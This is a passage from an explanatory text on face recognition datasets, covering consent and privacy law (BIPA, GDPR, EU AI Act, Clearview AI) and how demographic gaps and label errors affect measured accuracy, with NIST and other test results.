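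Merler and colleagues did not ask the people pictured for consent. They also conceded that their dataset was not balanced, because Flickr's users are not representative of the world's population. It could still help others study diversity.

IBM released the dataset in January 2019, and in March NBC News reported where the pictures had come from. Axios's *IBM trained facial recognition using Flickr images* (2019) notes that many of the photographers had never imagined such a use and that the people pictured had not consented. IBM replied that it wanted to make face recognition fairer, that it gave the data only to verified researchers, and that people could opt out.

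Opting out of IBM's dataset was difficult. Photographers had to email IBM links to the pictures they wanted removed, but IBM had not revealed whose accounts it had used (Price, 2019, *Millions of Flickr Photos Were Scraped to Train Facial Recognition Software*). NBC found that one photographer had more than 1,000 pictures in the set, of which IBM deleted only four (Robitzki, *Finders Keepers*). People who appeared in somebody else's photographs had even less chance of finding out that they were in the set.

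Some of the criticism overstated what the dataset could do. It contained no names, and the Microsoft intern rejected it because it lacked multiple pictures of the same person, which recognition systems usually need for training. Researchers did use it at least occasionally for its stated purpose, and the survey *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) lists two fairness studies that drew on it. But IBM's defence depended on benefits to people whom existing systems served badly, and IBM had not asked those people either.

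### The Illinois act and the lawsuits

Illinois passed its Biometric Information Privacy Act in 2008. It covers fingerprints, voiceprints, eye scans and scans of "hand or face geometry", but not photographs. Before collecting any of these identifiers, a private company must tell the person in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and get a written release. The act does not bind state or local government. People can sue without waiting for a regulator, and can claim $1,000 for a careless violation or $5,000 for a reckless or deliberate one. Since 2024, a company that repeatedly scans the same person in the same way owes these damages only once.

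Facebook agreed to pay $650 million to settle a case brought under the act. It had scanned the faces in photographs that Illinois users uploaded so that it could suggest whom to tag.

In 2020, Illinois residents whose photographs were in Diversity in Faces, including Janecyk and another Flickr user, Steven Vance, began suing the companies connected with it. Inside Privacy's *What the Diversity in Faces Litigation Means for Biometric Technologies* sets out the results:

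| Company sued | Outcome |
|---|---|
| IBM | Dismissed by agreement between the two sides |
| FaceFirst | Dismissed by agreement between the two sides |
| Microsoft | Judge ruled for the company, October 2022 |
| Amazon | Judge ruled for the company, October 2022 |
| Google | Judge ruled for the company, 2024 |

Microsoft obtained the dataset twice in February 2019, through a contractor in Washington state and an intern in New York. Both looked at some of the photographs, found them unsuitable and stopped. In *Vance et al v. Microsoft Corporation* (2022), Judge James Robart of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington rejected the claims because Illinois law applies only to events that happened "primarily and substantially" in Illinois, and he found that these had not.

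Vance and Janecyk argued that they lived in Illinois, had taken and uploaded the pictures there, and had been injured there. They added that Microsoft might have stored an encrypted copy in a Chicago data centre. Robart thought that link too slight, and noted that the relevant part of the act covers obtaining data, not storing it afterwards. He said the Facebook case was different because Facebook had scanned its users' photographs itself, whereas Flickr, Yahoo and IBM had done the collecting and measuring before Microsoft downloaded anything. There was also no evidence that Microsoft had profited.

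Robart decided the Amazon case on the same day (Perkins Coie, *Amazon and Microsoft Win Summary Judgment in Illinois BIPA Lawsuits*), so those two rulings are not independent. Willkie (2022), another law firm, notes that Amazon had also evaluated the dataset and decided against using it. The Google decision came later and reached the same result.

None of these rulings decided whether IBM broke the law. IBM bore the most responsibility because it had made the measurements, but its case ended by agreement. Robart also did not need to decide whether the measurements counted as protected identifiers. IBM's researchers had worked in New York, so IBM might also have been able to argue that the act did not apply to it.

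Another case further narrowed the act's protection for people who appear in other people's pictures. Courthouse News' *Ninth Circuit upholds Meta's victory over privacy claims* reports that people without Facebook accounts sued because Facebook had analysed their faces in photographs uploaded by others. The appeal judges ruled for Meta, reasoning that the data Facebook created could not identify non-users. Many people in scraped datasets are also unnamed, but a face template can later identify them if someone has a labelled picture to compare it with.

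The act is strict with dataset makers who scan faces in Illinois, or who scan its residents through a service the residents use there. It gives people little protection against a researcher in another state who downloads measurements that someone else made.

### Data protection law in Europe

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, covers any use of personal data, and a recognisable photograph is personal data. It is stricter about biometric data, and forbids processing it to identify a particular person unless an exception applies. Three of the exceptions correspond to the dataset makers' arguments.

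- The person has given explicit consent.
- The person has "manifestly made public" the data. The exception depends on what that person did, so it does not cover a picture that a friend posted.
- The processing is necessary for scientific research, has a basis in EU or national law, and comes with safeguards such as collecting no more than the research needs.

European law therefore does not always require researchers to ask the people pictured for consent. A university might rely on the research exception, but the details vary between countries, and it would need a legal basis and safeguards that the makers of the older datasets seldom described. It must normally also tell people that it holds their data, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. A company that sells face recognition would find it much harder to rely on the exception.

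The GDPR applies to companies outside the EU if they offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. Clearview AI has become the main test of whether regulators can enforce it against such companies.

### Clearview AI

Clearview, an American company, has scraped tens of billions of images from the web and made a template of each face. Police officers upload a photograph and get back similar faces with links to the source pages. Clearview's collection is a gallery, as the term was used earlier, and the person searched for never agreed to be in it.

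European regulators agreed that this was unlawful, and imposed the following fines:

| Country | Year | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | 2022 | €20 million |
| Greece | 2022 | €20 million |
| France | 2022 | €20 million, and €5.2 million in 2023 for not obeying the first order |
| United Kingdom | 2022 | £7.5 million |
| Netherlands | 2024 | €30.5 million |

The four EU countries' fines total €95.7 million. Clearview, which has no office in the EU, says European law does not apply to it and is not known to have paid any of them. The regulators also ordered it to delete people's data, but they have few ways to force an American company to comply. *60 miliard tváří*, Vlačihová's Czech article about Clearview and the face search engine PimEyes, concludes that the case is a test of Europe's ability to enforce data protection, and that the test is going badly.

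Britain kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, and its courts are still deciding whether the regulator had the power to fine Clearview. A tribunal overturned the fine in 2023, ruling that Clearview served foreign police forces, whose work fell outside the law. A higher tribunal sided with the regulator in 2025, and the case went to the Court of Appeal, with a hearing set for 19 to 21 October 2026, more than four years after the fine. Clearview argued that its product does not monitor anyone's behaviour and that an order to delete data could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*). The campaign group Privacy International replied that working for foreign police does not exempt a company (Rijo, 2026, *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*).

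American plaintiffs have changed what Clearview does more than European regulators have. In 2022 the company settled a case the American Civil Liberties Union had brought under the Illinois act. It agreed to stop giving most private companies in the United States access to its database and, for five years, to stop selling to anyone in Illinois, including the police. It kept its government customers elsewhere.

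Winning compensation has been harder. A separate set of class actions led to a settlement that a judge approved in March 2025. Clearview could not afford a large payment, so it offered the people in its database a 23% stake in the company, worth about $52 million at the time. They would receive money only if the company was sold, went public or met certain other conditions.

A federal appeals court threw out the settlement in July 2026. The judges thought the lawyers had designed it largely to keep their own chance of a large fee, according to Bilyk (2026) in *Clearview biometrics settlement tossed; Lawyers didn’t represent everyone involved, judges say*. Law360's *7th Circ. Nixes Clearview AI Privacy Deal Over Class Rift* adds that nobody representing the nationwide class had agreed to the benefits, which the court called "meager". The people in the database have therefore received nothing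 from the settlement.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act contains a ban that seems aimed at Clearview. Since 2 February 2025 it has been illegal to sell, put into service or use an AI system that creates or expands a face recognition database by "untargeted scraping" of facial images from the internet or CCTV footage. The ban applies to companies and public bodies, including foreign ones that sell or use such a system in the EU. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

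Most of the datasets in the earlier sections would probably fall outside the AI Act's ban on untargeted face scraping. The act does not apply to AI systems developed and used solely for scientific research, or to research and development on a system before it goes on the market. In guidelines from February 2025, the European Commission also excluded collections of faces used only to train or test models, if nobody is identified. The ban does not cover scraping for particular people, which counts as targeted. The makers of MS-Celeb-1M might have argued that their scraping was targeted because they began with a list of names, though the argument is weaker for a list of 100,000. The GDPR applies in all these cases, so a scraped dataset that complies with the AI Act can still break data protection law.

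This aims the ban mainly at galleries, where Dulhanty and Wong's results suggest people are more exposed. It does much less for people who object to systems being trained on their faces at all.

The act also sets data quality rules for systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems that identify people at a distance, but not those that only verify that someone is who they claim to be. Developers will have to record where their data came from and, for personal data, the original reason for collecting it. The training and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible, and developers must check them for biases that could lead to discrimination.

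These rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers have postponed them to 2 December 2027 for this group of systems. They do not require consent, so they would allow a company to use photographs of people who had never heard of it, provided that the people were varied enough.

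## Who is missing from face datasets, and how does that affect measured accuracy?

In 2018 Joy Buolamwini of MIT and Timnit Gebru of Microsoft Research published *Gender Shades*, which made the composition of face datasets a public issue. They tested products that classify faces as male or female. This is facial analysis, so their results are not evidence about verification or identification, though people have often quoted them as if they were.

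Buolamwini and Gebru began by grading the faces in existing benchmarks on the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to divide skin into six types. They counted the first three types as lighter and the last three as darker. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of IJB-A, the first of the test sets made for US intelligence, and 86.2% of Adience, a set of Flickr photographs for guessing age and gender. Darker-skinned women made up 4.4% of IJB-A, so a system could misclassify all of them and still score more than 95% on that benchmark.

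They then built a more balanced test from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. About 45% were women and 46% had darker skin. The table shows how often three commercial products got the gender wrong.

| Product | Lighter men | Lighter women | Darker men | Darker women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.0% | 1.7% | 6.0% | 20.8% |
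| Face++ (Megvii) | 0.8% | 6.0% | 0.7% | 34.5% |
| IBM | 0.3% | 7.1% | 12.0% | 34.7% |

Two of the products had error rates closer to the 50% expected from random guessing than to their own error rates on lighter-skinned men. The average over all 1,270 faces hid this gap. Microsoft's overall error was 6.3%, which would have looked respectable on a leaderboard.

Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in *Actionable Auditing* (2019), after all three companies had released new versions. The error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen to 1.5% at Microsoft, 4.1% at Face++ and 17.0% at IBM. It was 31.4% at Amazon and 22.5% at Kairos, which the first study had not covered. The contrast suggests that public criticism pushed the first three companies to improve. But both audits used the same photographs, so some of the gain may be specific to those images.

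### NIST's test of recognition

Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, tested whether face recognition works less well for some groups. They ran 189 mostly commercial algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The photographs came from four US government collections: mugshots, visa photographs, photographs from applications for immigration benefits, and photographs taken at border crossings.

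Only the mugshots came with records of the person's race. For the other collections, the team used country of birth as a proxy for race and included only 24 countries with little long-distance immigration. How well such labels describe people is a separate problem.

False match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false non-match rates usually differed by a factor of less than 3. On the good-quality application photographs, false match rates were highest among people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia and lowest among East Europeans. On mugshots, they were highest among American Indians. Women had higher false match rates than men, though sex mattered less than race, and rates were also higher among children and the elderly.

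The threshold explains much of why false matches vary more. Almost every system uses one threshold for everybody because it can't adjust the threshold to who is in the picture. That threshold lies at the far end of the range of scores for photos of two different people, where a small shift in scores has a large effect on the false match rate.

If similarity scores for pairs of strangers follow a bell curve and the threshold is four standard deviations above their average, about 3 pairs in 100,000 will reach it. If another group's scores are only half a standard deviation higher, about 23 pairs in 100,000 will reach the same threshold, roughly seven times as many.

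Genuine pairs are less sensitive to a shift in scores because the threshold is closer to the middle of their curve. If their scores follow a bell curve and the threshold is two standard deviations below their average, the system misses 2.3% of them. Lowering one group's genuine scores by half a standard deviation raises that to 6.7%, nearly three times as many. Real scores do not follow a bell curve exactly, but the pattern is the same.

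Many earlier academic studies missed the problem because they gave each group its own threshold, chosen to produce the same false match rate, and then compared miss rates. Grother and colleagues point out that this hides the differences in false matches, because a real system has only one threshold.

Which groups had the highest rates of false non-matches depended on the type of photograph. On mugshots, which police take with standard equipment and lighting, white and African American people had the lowest rates, and Asian and American Indian people had higher ones. On lower-quality border photographs, rates were generally highest for people born in Africa and the Caribbean, especially older people.

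The team also tested searches on 1.6 million FBI mugshots and found more false alarms for African American women. But some highly accurate search algorithms showed no detectable differences in false alarms between groups. In its announcement, NIST noted that the most equitable search algorithms were also among the most accurate.

### What do the latest figures show?

Error rates still differ widely between groups in some newer algorithms. In June 2026 Grother presented results for a 2023 verification algorithm from the Slovak company Innovatrics. At a single threshold, it falsely matched different Polish men aged 20 to 35 in about 1 in 16,000 comparisons, Kenyan women aged 20 or under in about 1 in 200, and Nigerian women over 65 in 1 in 72.

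NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, updated in December 2025, describes the equivalent test for searches. The gallery has 727,975 border-crossing photographs of about 350,000 adults, and the searches use better photographs from application offices. NIST divides the people into eight groups by sex and region of birth (East Asia, South Asia, West Africa and Eastern Europe).

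For one algorithm, the false alarm rate was about 200 times higher for East Asian women than for East European women, and about 19 times higher for West African women. For another algorithm, no group's rate was more than three times the rate for East European women.

The makeup of the gallery accounts for part of the first algorithm's gap. The gallery held 94,115 East Asian women and 27,994 East European women, so a search for an East Asian woman compared her with about 3.4 times as many women from her own group. The remaining gap is about 60-fold, assuming that false matches happen only within a group and that each person has about the same number of photographs.

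For West African women the adjustment goes the other way. Because the gallery held only 10,675 of them, the 19-fold gap implies that the algorithm mistakes one West African woman for another about 50 times as often as it does with East European women. On these rough assumptions, the algorithm performs about equally badly on the two groups, although the raw figures are 200 and 19.

Companies emphasise their best results. Biometric Update's *Idemia claims fairest facial verification among most accurate algorithms* reports Idemia's 2022 claim that its verification algorithm had near-identical false match rates across groups and was more than twice as fair as the 20 most accurate competing algorithms. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced top results in NIST's search benchmark in August of that year.

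Soon after the 2019 tests, the Security Industry Association, a trade body, published *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics*. It stresses that the best search algorithms had "undetectable" differences between demographic groups, and that their developers included suppliers to the FBI and US border control. It adds that even large ratios can describe rare errors. One algorithm's false match rate was ten times higher for Black women than for white men, but still only 0.1%.

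The association is right that some algorithms have very small gaps, so face recognition doesn't have to be much worse for some groups. But a buyer can't assume that any good algorithm is one of them. In September 2026, Singal (2026) reported in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* that differences between groups persisted even as the leaders in NIST's verification test changed. A month earlier, Singal (2026) had reported in *NIST 1:1 results show facial verification accuracy race is tightening* that the leading algorithms were converging in accuracy, so developers were competing more on performance across demographic groups and on difficult photographs.

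The argument about rare errors works for verification, but in a search of 10,000 people, a false match rate of 0.1% makes at least one false alarm almost certain.

NIST's test also leaves people out. Its search table covers only adults, does not separate them by age, and includes no one from the Americas or the Middle East. NIST avoids countries with much recent migration between continents, such as the United States, so that birthplace is a better guide to ethnicity. A police force in Chicago therefore cannot use the table to find the error rate for Black Americans, or for American Indians, who had the most false matches in the 2019 mugshot tests.

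### What does a higher false match rate do to a search?

The formula given earlier puts the chance of a false alarm at 26% when the false match rate is 0.00003 and the gallery has 10,000 people. For a group whose rate is ten times higher, the chance is:

1 − (1 − 0.0003)^10,000 ≈ 0.95

So 95% of searches for people from that group who are not in the gallery would return at least one wrong person.

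This assumes that the higher rate applies to every comparison, which would be true if everyone in the gallery belonged to the same group. NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* gives a version for mixed galleries. If the gallery has nⱼ people from group j, and FMRᵢⱼ is the rate at which people from group i falsely match people from group j, the chance for someone from group i is:

1 − Πⱼ (1 − FMRᵢⱼ)^nⱼ

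The symbol Π means multiplying the terms for all the groups together. Suppose false matches happen only within a group. If the group with the higher rate makes up a tenth of the gallery, or 1,000 people, the chance of a false alarm falls from 95% to 26%. If the group makes up 47.5% of the gallery, as Black people do in the photographs in the FBI mugshot set described earlier, the chance is 76%.

People who are over-represented in a gallery face more false alarms even if the algorithm is no worse at telling them apart. If it is worse, the two effects multiply. The number of false alarms also depends on how often the operator searches for people from each group.

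Grother gives an example of a gallery of 100,000 people, in which one group of 20,000 has a false match rate of 1 in 100,000 and the other 80,000 have a rate of 1 in 10 million. If the operator runs 1,000 searches for people from each group who are not in the gallery, the system raises about 200 false alarms for the smaller group, 96% of the total, and 8 for the larger one.

The simplification that false matches happen only within a group does not always hold. NIST found that one algorithm often matched young men with young women. The formula also does not apply to algorithms that hold the false alarm rate steady as the gallery grows. Grother and colleagues say that this adjustment also reduces the differences between groups.

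When police search without a similarity threshold, the person reviewing the candidates must decide whether any of them match, and people are often poor at comparing unfamiliar faces. Grother and colleagues cite evidence that reviewers' accuracy also varies with the sex and race of both the reviewer and the people in the photographs.

The trade association wrote in its response to the 2019 tests that more than a decade of American police use of face recognition had produced no known mistaken arrest. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States by March 2026, mostly of Black people. Christopher Gatlin spent 17 months in custody for an assault he did not commit, after software matched him to a grainy picture of a hooded man with a partly hidden face.

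The nine cases cannot be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody knows how many mistaken arrests went unnoticed or how many searches police ran on each group. They also involve human failures, such as police arresting Gatlin without corroborating evidence. No algorithm could have made a reliable match from the photograph in his case.

Where face recognition is used can add to the problem, as it did at the pharmacy chain Rite Aid. Between 2012 and 2020 the company used it to spot suspected shoplifters, mainly in shops in non-white neighbourhoods. Staff acted on false matches, confronting customers and searching an 11-year-old girl. US regulators later found higher false match rates in shops serving mostly Black and Asian communities and banned the company from using the technology in its stores for five years. Even if the algorithm had equal error rates for all groups, people in non-white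 neighbourhoods would have been at greater risk of a false match because Rite Aid scanned them more.

### Does under-representation cause the gaps?

A common explanation is that developers train on too few faces from some groups for the network to learn to tell those people apart. This is plausible because Western film stars and politicians dominate the celebrity datasets scraped from the web.

The best-known evidence that training data affects accuracy across groups comes from tests the U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2019. Algorithms developed in the United States had many more false matches on Asian faces than on white ones, but some algorithms developed in Asia showed no such gap. Several developed in China had low false match rates on East Asian faces. Patrick Grother of NIST called the results "an encouraging sign" that more diverse training data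 may help.

However, a NIST staff member told Scientific American that nobody there knew what those algorithms had been trained on, and NIST did not study the causes. Developers in China might also have tuned their systems on Chinese faces, or chosen a design that suited those faces. Low false match rates for one group also did not carry over to everyone. An algorithm from the Chinese company CloudWalk, which Grother used to examine whether the most accurate algorithm is unbiased, had low rates on Chinese faces but rates of up to about 1 in 150 for some other people.

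Experimenters can test the explanation directly by changing only the training set. Vítor Albiero, Kai Zhang and Kevin Bowyer did this for the accuracy gap between men and women in a 2020 paper, *How Does Gender Balance in Training Data Affect Face Recognition Accuracy?* They trained 42 networks on seven mixtures of men and women, using two training datasets and three training methods. Equal numbers of men and women did not produce equal accuracy. The gap was smallest when the training set had more men than women, but that mixture did not give the best accuracy for either sex.

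Matthew Gwilliam and colleagues found something similar for race in *Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets* (2021). Networks trained only on African faces showed less bias than those trained on a racially balanced set.

In both experiments, changing who was in the training set changed the gaps in accuracy, so training data does matter. But the results are evidence against the simple remedy of including equal numbers from each group, because a group can be harder to recognise for reasons other than how many of its members are in the training set.

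Photography also affects measured accuracy, mainly through false non-matches. NIST notes that poor lighting can underexpose dark-skinned faces and strong lighting can overexpose fair ones. Cameras that are not adjusted for very tall or short people photograph them at an angle. These problems can make two pictures of the same person look less alike. The reversal between mugshots and border photographs in the 2019 tests fits this explanation, since African Americans had some of the lowest false non-match rates when the pictures were good.

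Accuracy also varies with age. An algorithm that Clearview supplied in 2024 failed to recognise 15.5% of girls and 22.3% of boys ten years after they were photographed in their early teens. Grother attributes the higher error rates to how fast teenagers' faces change. More training photographs of teenagers might help, but the network would still have to recognise people whose faces had changed a great deal.

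Poor image quality can also increase false matches. Grother shows that comparing very small images, such as 32 by 24 pixels, can produce high similarity scores for different people, and that false matches become more common as heads turn away from the camera. On high-quality frontal portraits, however, NIST says that false matches occur mainly because faces resemble one another, and that they can vary between groups when one is under-represented in training. The training-data explanation is therefore strongest for false matches on good photographs.

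Diano, Biesseck and colleagues (2026), in *UFPR-PEs*, tried to separate image quality from group membership. They took 547,519 video frames of 5,103 Brazilian politicians who had declared their own race or colour in election records, divided the frames into easy, medium and hard sets, and tested one widely used type of network on each. The network ranked the right person first for 99.97% of the easy frames, 98.97% of the medium ones and 19.10% of the hard ones. The gaps between racial groups were small on the first two sets and larger on the third, where white politicians did best and those who had declared themselves yellow (the Brazilian census term for people of East Asian descent) or indigenous did worst.

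These figures are weaker evidence about image quality than they appear, because the team defined difficulty by the similarity score between a frame and the person's official portrait. Easy frames scored at least 0.60, so near-perfect accuracy on them is almost guaranteed. If a network gave lower scores to one group's matching images, more of that group's frames would count as hard, and sorting by difficulty would hide part of the gap. A better test would measure blur, lighting and head angle independently of the similarity score.

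Errors in the test data can also create apparent gaps. The trade association points out that the 2019 false match rates were far higher for people born in Somalia than for people born in neighbouring countries. One of the most accurate algorithms had a rate of about 1% for Somalia and 0.07% for Ethiopia, though the largest ethnic groups in the two countries are closely related. If a database holds the same person under two identities, a correct match between the two records counts as a false match. Such duplicates may explain some of the Somali figure, but nobody has shown that they do. They could not easily account for a pattern found across many countries and several databases.

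### The British police database

British police use facial recognition software to compare pictures from crime scenes with a national database of custody photographs. In December 2025 the Home Office published tests of the software by the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's national measurement institute. At a lower threshold for declaring a match, searches for people who were not in the database returned a false match for 0.04% of white people, 4.0% of Asian people and 5.5% of Black people. The rate was 0.4% for Black men and 9.9% for Black women.

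As in Gender Shades, the average for Black people therefore describes neither sex well, but this test measured identification. The test is also closer to police work than a vendor's benchmark is, because the laboratory examined software that police forces were already using.

Raising the threshold reduced the differences. The Guardian reported that month that police leaders had known of the bias since September 2024 and had ordered a higher threshold. They reversed the decision a month later because forces complained about getting fewer leads. The share of searches that produced a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%.

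Some of the lost matches were presumably correct, so the forces had a reason to object. But the lower threshold gave them more leads while the harm fell mostly on Black and Asian people and on women. The Home Office said it had bought a replacement algorithm that showed no statistically significant bias in independent tests. That agrees with NIST's finding that the choice of algorithm matters a great deal.

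### When measures of fairness disagree

Buyers often want a single number for fairness, and several exist. NIST lists the highest error rate in any group divided by the lowest, the highest divided by an average, and the Gini coefficient, used earlier to measure how unevenly researchers use benchmarks. The average can be the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of the n group rates. An international standard requires testers to report the Gini coefficient and the ratio of the highest rate to the geometric mean.

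They need not agree. Suppose two algorithms have the following false match rates per 100,000 comparisons in four groups, with the same average.

| | Algorithm A | Algorithm B |
|---|---|---|
| Rates in the four groups | 1, 5, 5, 5 | 3, 3, 3, 7 |
| Average | 4 | 4 |
| Highest ÷ lowest | 5.0 | 2.3 |
| Highest ÷ geometric mean | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Lower is better for all three measures. B does better on the first, A does better on the second, and the Gini coefficient does not distinguish between them. The choice depends on whether it is worse for one group to have an unusually high rate, as in B, or an unusually low one, as in A.

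Sanon (2026), in *Certifying fairness in face recognition*, reports research by the testing company Fime and academic partners that similarly concluded that no single measure can reliably assess bias in these systems. The type of search also affects measured accuracy. In the Brazilian test, indigenous politicians were among the worst recognised in hard frames when everyone being searched for was in the gallery, but did best when the person might be absent.

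A claim like Idemia's, that an algorithm is "twice as fair" as its rivals, is hard to interpret without the fairness measure and the underlying error rates. Each group's error rates at the threshold the buyer will use are more informative. A system could receive a fairness certificate based on one summary number and still fail another reasonable measure.

### The objection to inclusion

Some critics think improving these systems for people they serve badly is the wrong goal, because a system that works equally well on everyone would still be used more on some people than on others. Nabil Hassein, a programmer, argued in a 2017 essay, *Against Black Inclusion in Facial Recognition*, that Black Americans have no reason to help the state recognise them more reliably, because police already watch and arrest them disproportionately.

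Attempts to improve coverage can also harm the people they are meant to help. In 2019 the New York Daily News reported that contractors collecting face scans for Google had sought out homeless Black people in Atlanta and offered them $5 gift cards. Google wanted darker-skinned faces so that its phones would unlock reliably for everyone. Some participants said they had not understood that they were being scanned.

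Face recognition can still identify people who are missing from its training data, as Dulhanty and Wong's experiment showed. NIST's results suggest that poor coverage mainly makes a system mistake one person for another, so a group that stays out of the training data may face more wrongful stops without escaping surveillance. People also use face recognition to unlock phones, prove their identity to a bank or pass through a border gate, and errors there shut them out.

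This reply addresses only part of Hassein's argument. A false match hurts people mistaken for someone else, but an accurate match can also hurt someone, such as a protester whom police identify from a photograph. Better accuracy reduces only the first kind of harm, and it may make police more willing to buy the technology. Whether inclusion is good for a group therefore depends on the system's purpose and whether the law limits its use.

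The case for including more people also depends on whether a dataset is used for training or testing. A developer may want millions of faces for training, but Buolamwini and Gebru needed only 1,270 to reveal a large gap in accuracy. A balanced test set exposes few people, and a bad result can be a reason not to use the product as well as a reason to improve it. Those who build a test set can also ask people for consent first, as Sony did for its FHIBE benchmark.

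## Can people be labelled correctly from a photograph?

Every error rate in the last section depends on labels. To count a false match, a tester must know that two photographs show different people. To compare groups, the tester must also know which group each person belongs to. Dataset makers get these labels from search engines, software, or workers who may look at each picture for only a few seconds.

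Some labels are plain mistakes, such as the wrong name under a photograph. Others use categories that have no agreed boundaries, such as race. Still others describe something a photograph cannot show, such as a criminal character. More careful labelling would correct the wrong names but would not solve the other two problems.

### Wrong names

Guo, Zhang and colleagues at Microsoft deliberately left pictures of the wrong people in the training images of *MS-Celeb-1M* (2016), because checking every image by hand was impractical and they wanted others to develop methods that could cope with mistakes. One picture filed under Steve Jobs blends his face with that of Ashton Kutcher, who played him in a film.

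The researchers took far more care over the test images. They labelled about 30,000 candidate pictures themselves, and at least two of them judged each one. They could open the web page a picture came from, and they settled disagreements by discussion. This took hundreds of hours and produced two images for each of 1,500 celebrities.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *The Devil of Face Recognition is in the Noise*, checked parts of several face datasets by hand and found that in those with more than a million images, typically over 30% of the labels were wrong or doubtful. A network trained on a cleaned portion of MS-Celeb-1M, a fifth the size of the full dataset, did about as well as one trained on all of it.

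Later teams cleaned MS-Celeb-1M with software, but errors survived. Wu and colleagues found Arnold Schwarzenegger labelled as three different people in the cleaned version MS1MV2. *Different Defects, Different Effects* (Dias, Pinto and colleagues, 2026) found that another cleaned version, MS1MV3, split the pictures of 1,887 people between two or more identities. The paper's software also flagged about 51,000 images, 1% of the total, as cartoons, paintings, statues and other things that are not photographs of real people.

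These remaining mistakes do little harm to the trained network's accuracy. When Dias and colleagues merged the split identities and retrained the same network, its average accuracy on five benchmarks rose from 97.20% to 97.23%, which is within the variation between training runs. The retrained network did, however, reach the original's best accuracy in about 22% fewer training steps.

Split identities matter more in a test set, where they can inflate the false match rate, as they may have done in the Somali figures. *How Technology Impacts and Compares to Humans in Socially Consequential Arenas* (2022) describes other problems in two test sets, LFW and CelebA (about 200,000 celebrity photographs). One identity is Neela Rasgotra, a fictional character, and another is All That Remains, a band. Some people appear only in black-and-white pictures, so a system could match them without using their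 faces.

### How common are wrong labels in test sets?

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) looked for wrong labels in ten well-known datasets of images, text and sound. Checking every item by hand would have cost too much, so they used software to choose which items people should check.

They first had a model estimate the probability of each possible label for each item, without having learned from that item's own label. They then calculated a margin:

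margin = p(given label) − highest p(any other label)

If a picture is labelled "cat" and the model gives 0.02 to cat and 0.95 to fox, the margin is −0.93. The team estimated how many labels in each dataset were wrong and flagged that number of items, starting with those that had the lowest margins. Five online workers then reviewed each flagged item, or a random sample of the flagged items in the two largest datasets. They could choose the original label, the model's alternative, both or neither. The team counted a label as wrong if fewer than three of the five chose it.

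On average, the workers confirmed 51% of the flagged items as errors. The table shows the share of all items that were mislabelled in six of the ten datasets.

| Dataset | What it contains | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny pictures in 10 categories | 0.54% |
| IMDB | Film reviews | 2.90% |
| ImageNet | Photographs in 1,000 categories | 5.83% |
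| CIFAR-100 | Tiny pictures in 100 categories | 5.85% |
| QuickDraw | Sketches of objects | 10.12% |

The average for all ten was 3.3%. MNIST has only 15 wrong labels among 10,000 digits, but the best methods make about 13 mistakes, so a higher score may mean only that a model has reproduced the labellers' errors.

The average is a minimum, because people checked only the items that the software flagged. When experts reviewed a sample of unflagged ImageNet images, they judged 16% of them mislabelled, which would bring the total for ImageNet to about 20%. But over half of these were counted as mislabelled because a second label was correct as well as the original, as when a picture shows two objects. Only 3.2% of the unflagged images clearly belonged under the alternative label instead.

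Correcting the errors hardly changed the order of 34 ImageNet models on the full test, but changed it substantially on the 1,428 images where workers had agreed on a new label. On those images, NASNet, a large network, fell from first to 29th, and ResNet-18, a much smaller one, rose from last to first. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that larger networks had learned to reproduce the labellers' systematic mistakes. They calculate that ResNet-18 would beat the larger ResNet-50 on the corrected test if originally mislabelled images made up 9% of it instead of 2.9%.

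How they found the errors may explain part of this reversal. They used ResNet-50 to flag the ImageNet pictures and to propose the alternative labels, so every corrected label is one that ResNet-50 had scored highly. ResNet-18 has a similar design and may tend to score labels the same way. The finding is a good reason to correct a test set before using it to choose a model, but it is weaker evidence that small models are better on messy data.

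### Who decides a person's race?

A mislabelled digit usually has a right answer that people can look up or agree on, but a racial label often does not. The MS-Celeb-1M paper stated that its list of a million celebrities covered all the major races, listed as "Caucasian, Mongoloid, and Negroid", terms from a discredited racial science. It also treated the size of the list as a guarantee of its diversity. A later estimate put MS-Celeb-1M at 76.3% Caucasian, 14.5% African, 6.6% Asian and 2.6% Indian.

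That estimate comes from Wang, Deng and colleagues (2018), in *Racial Faces in-the-Wild*, who used MS-Celeb-1M to make a more balanced test set. Racial Faces in the Wild (RFW) has about 3,000 people in each of four groups. The team used two methods to assign people to groups:

- For the Asian and Indian groups, they used the nationality given in Freebase, an online database of facts about well-known people.
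- For the Caucasian and African groups, they used Face++, a commercial product that estimates race from a face. They kept a person only if the software gave the same answer for most of that person's pictures, and they checked some low-confidence images by hand.

Nationality is a poor guide to appearance in a country as varied as India. The software, by contrast, leaves too little variety, because it discards anyone it cannot classify consistently and keeps those who best fit its model of an African or a Caucasian face.

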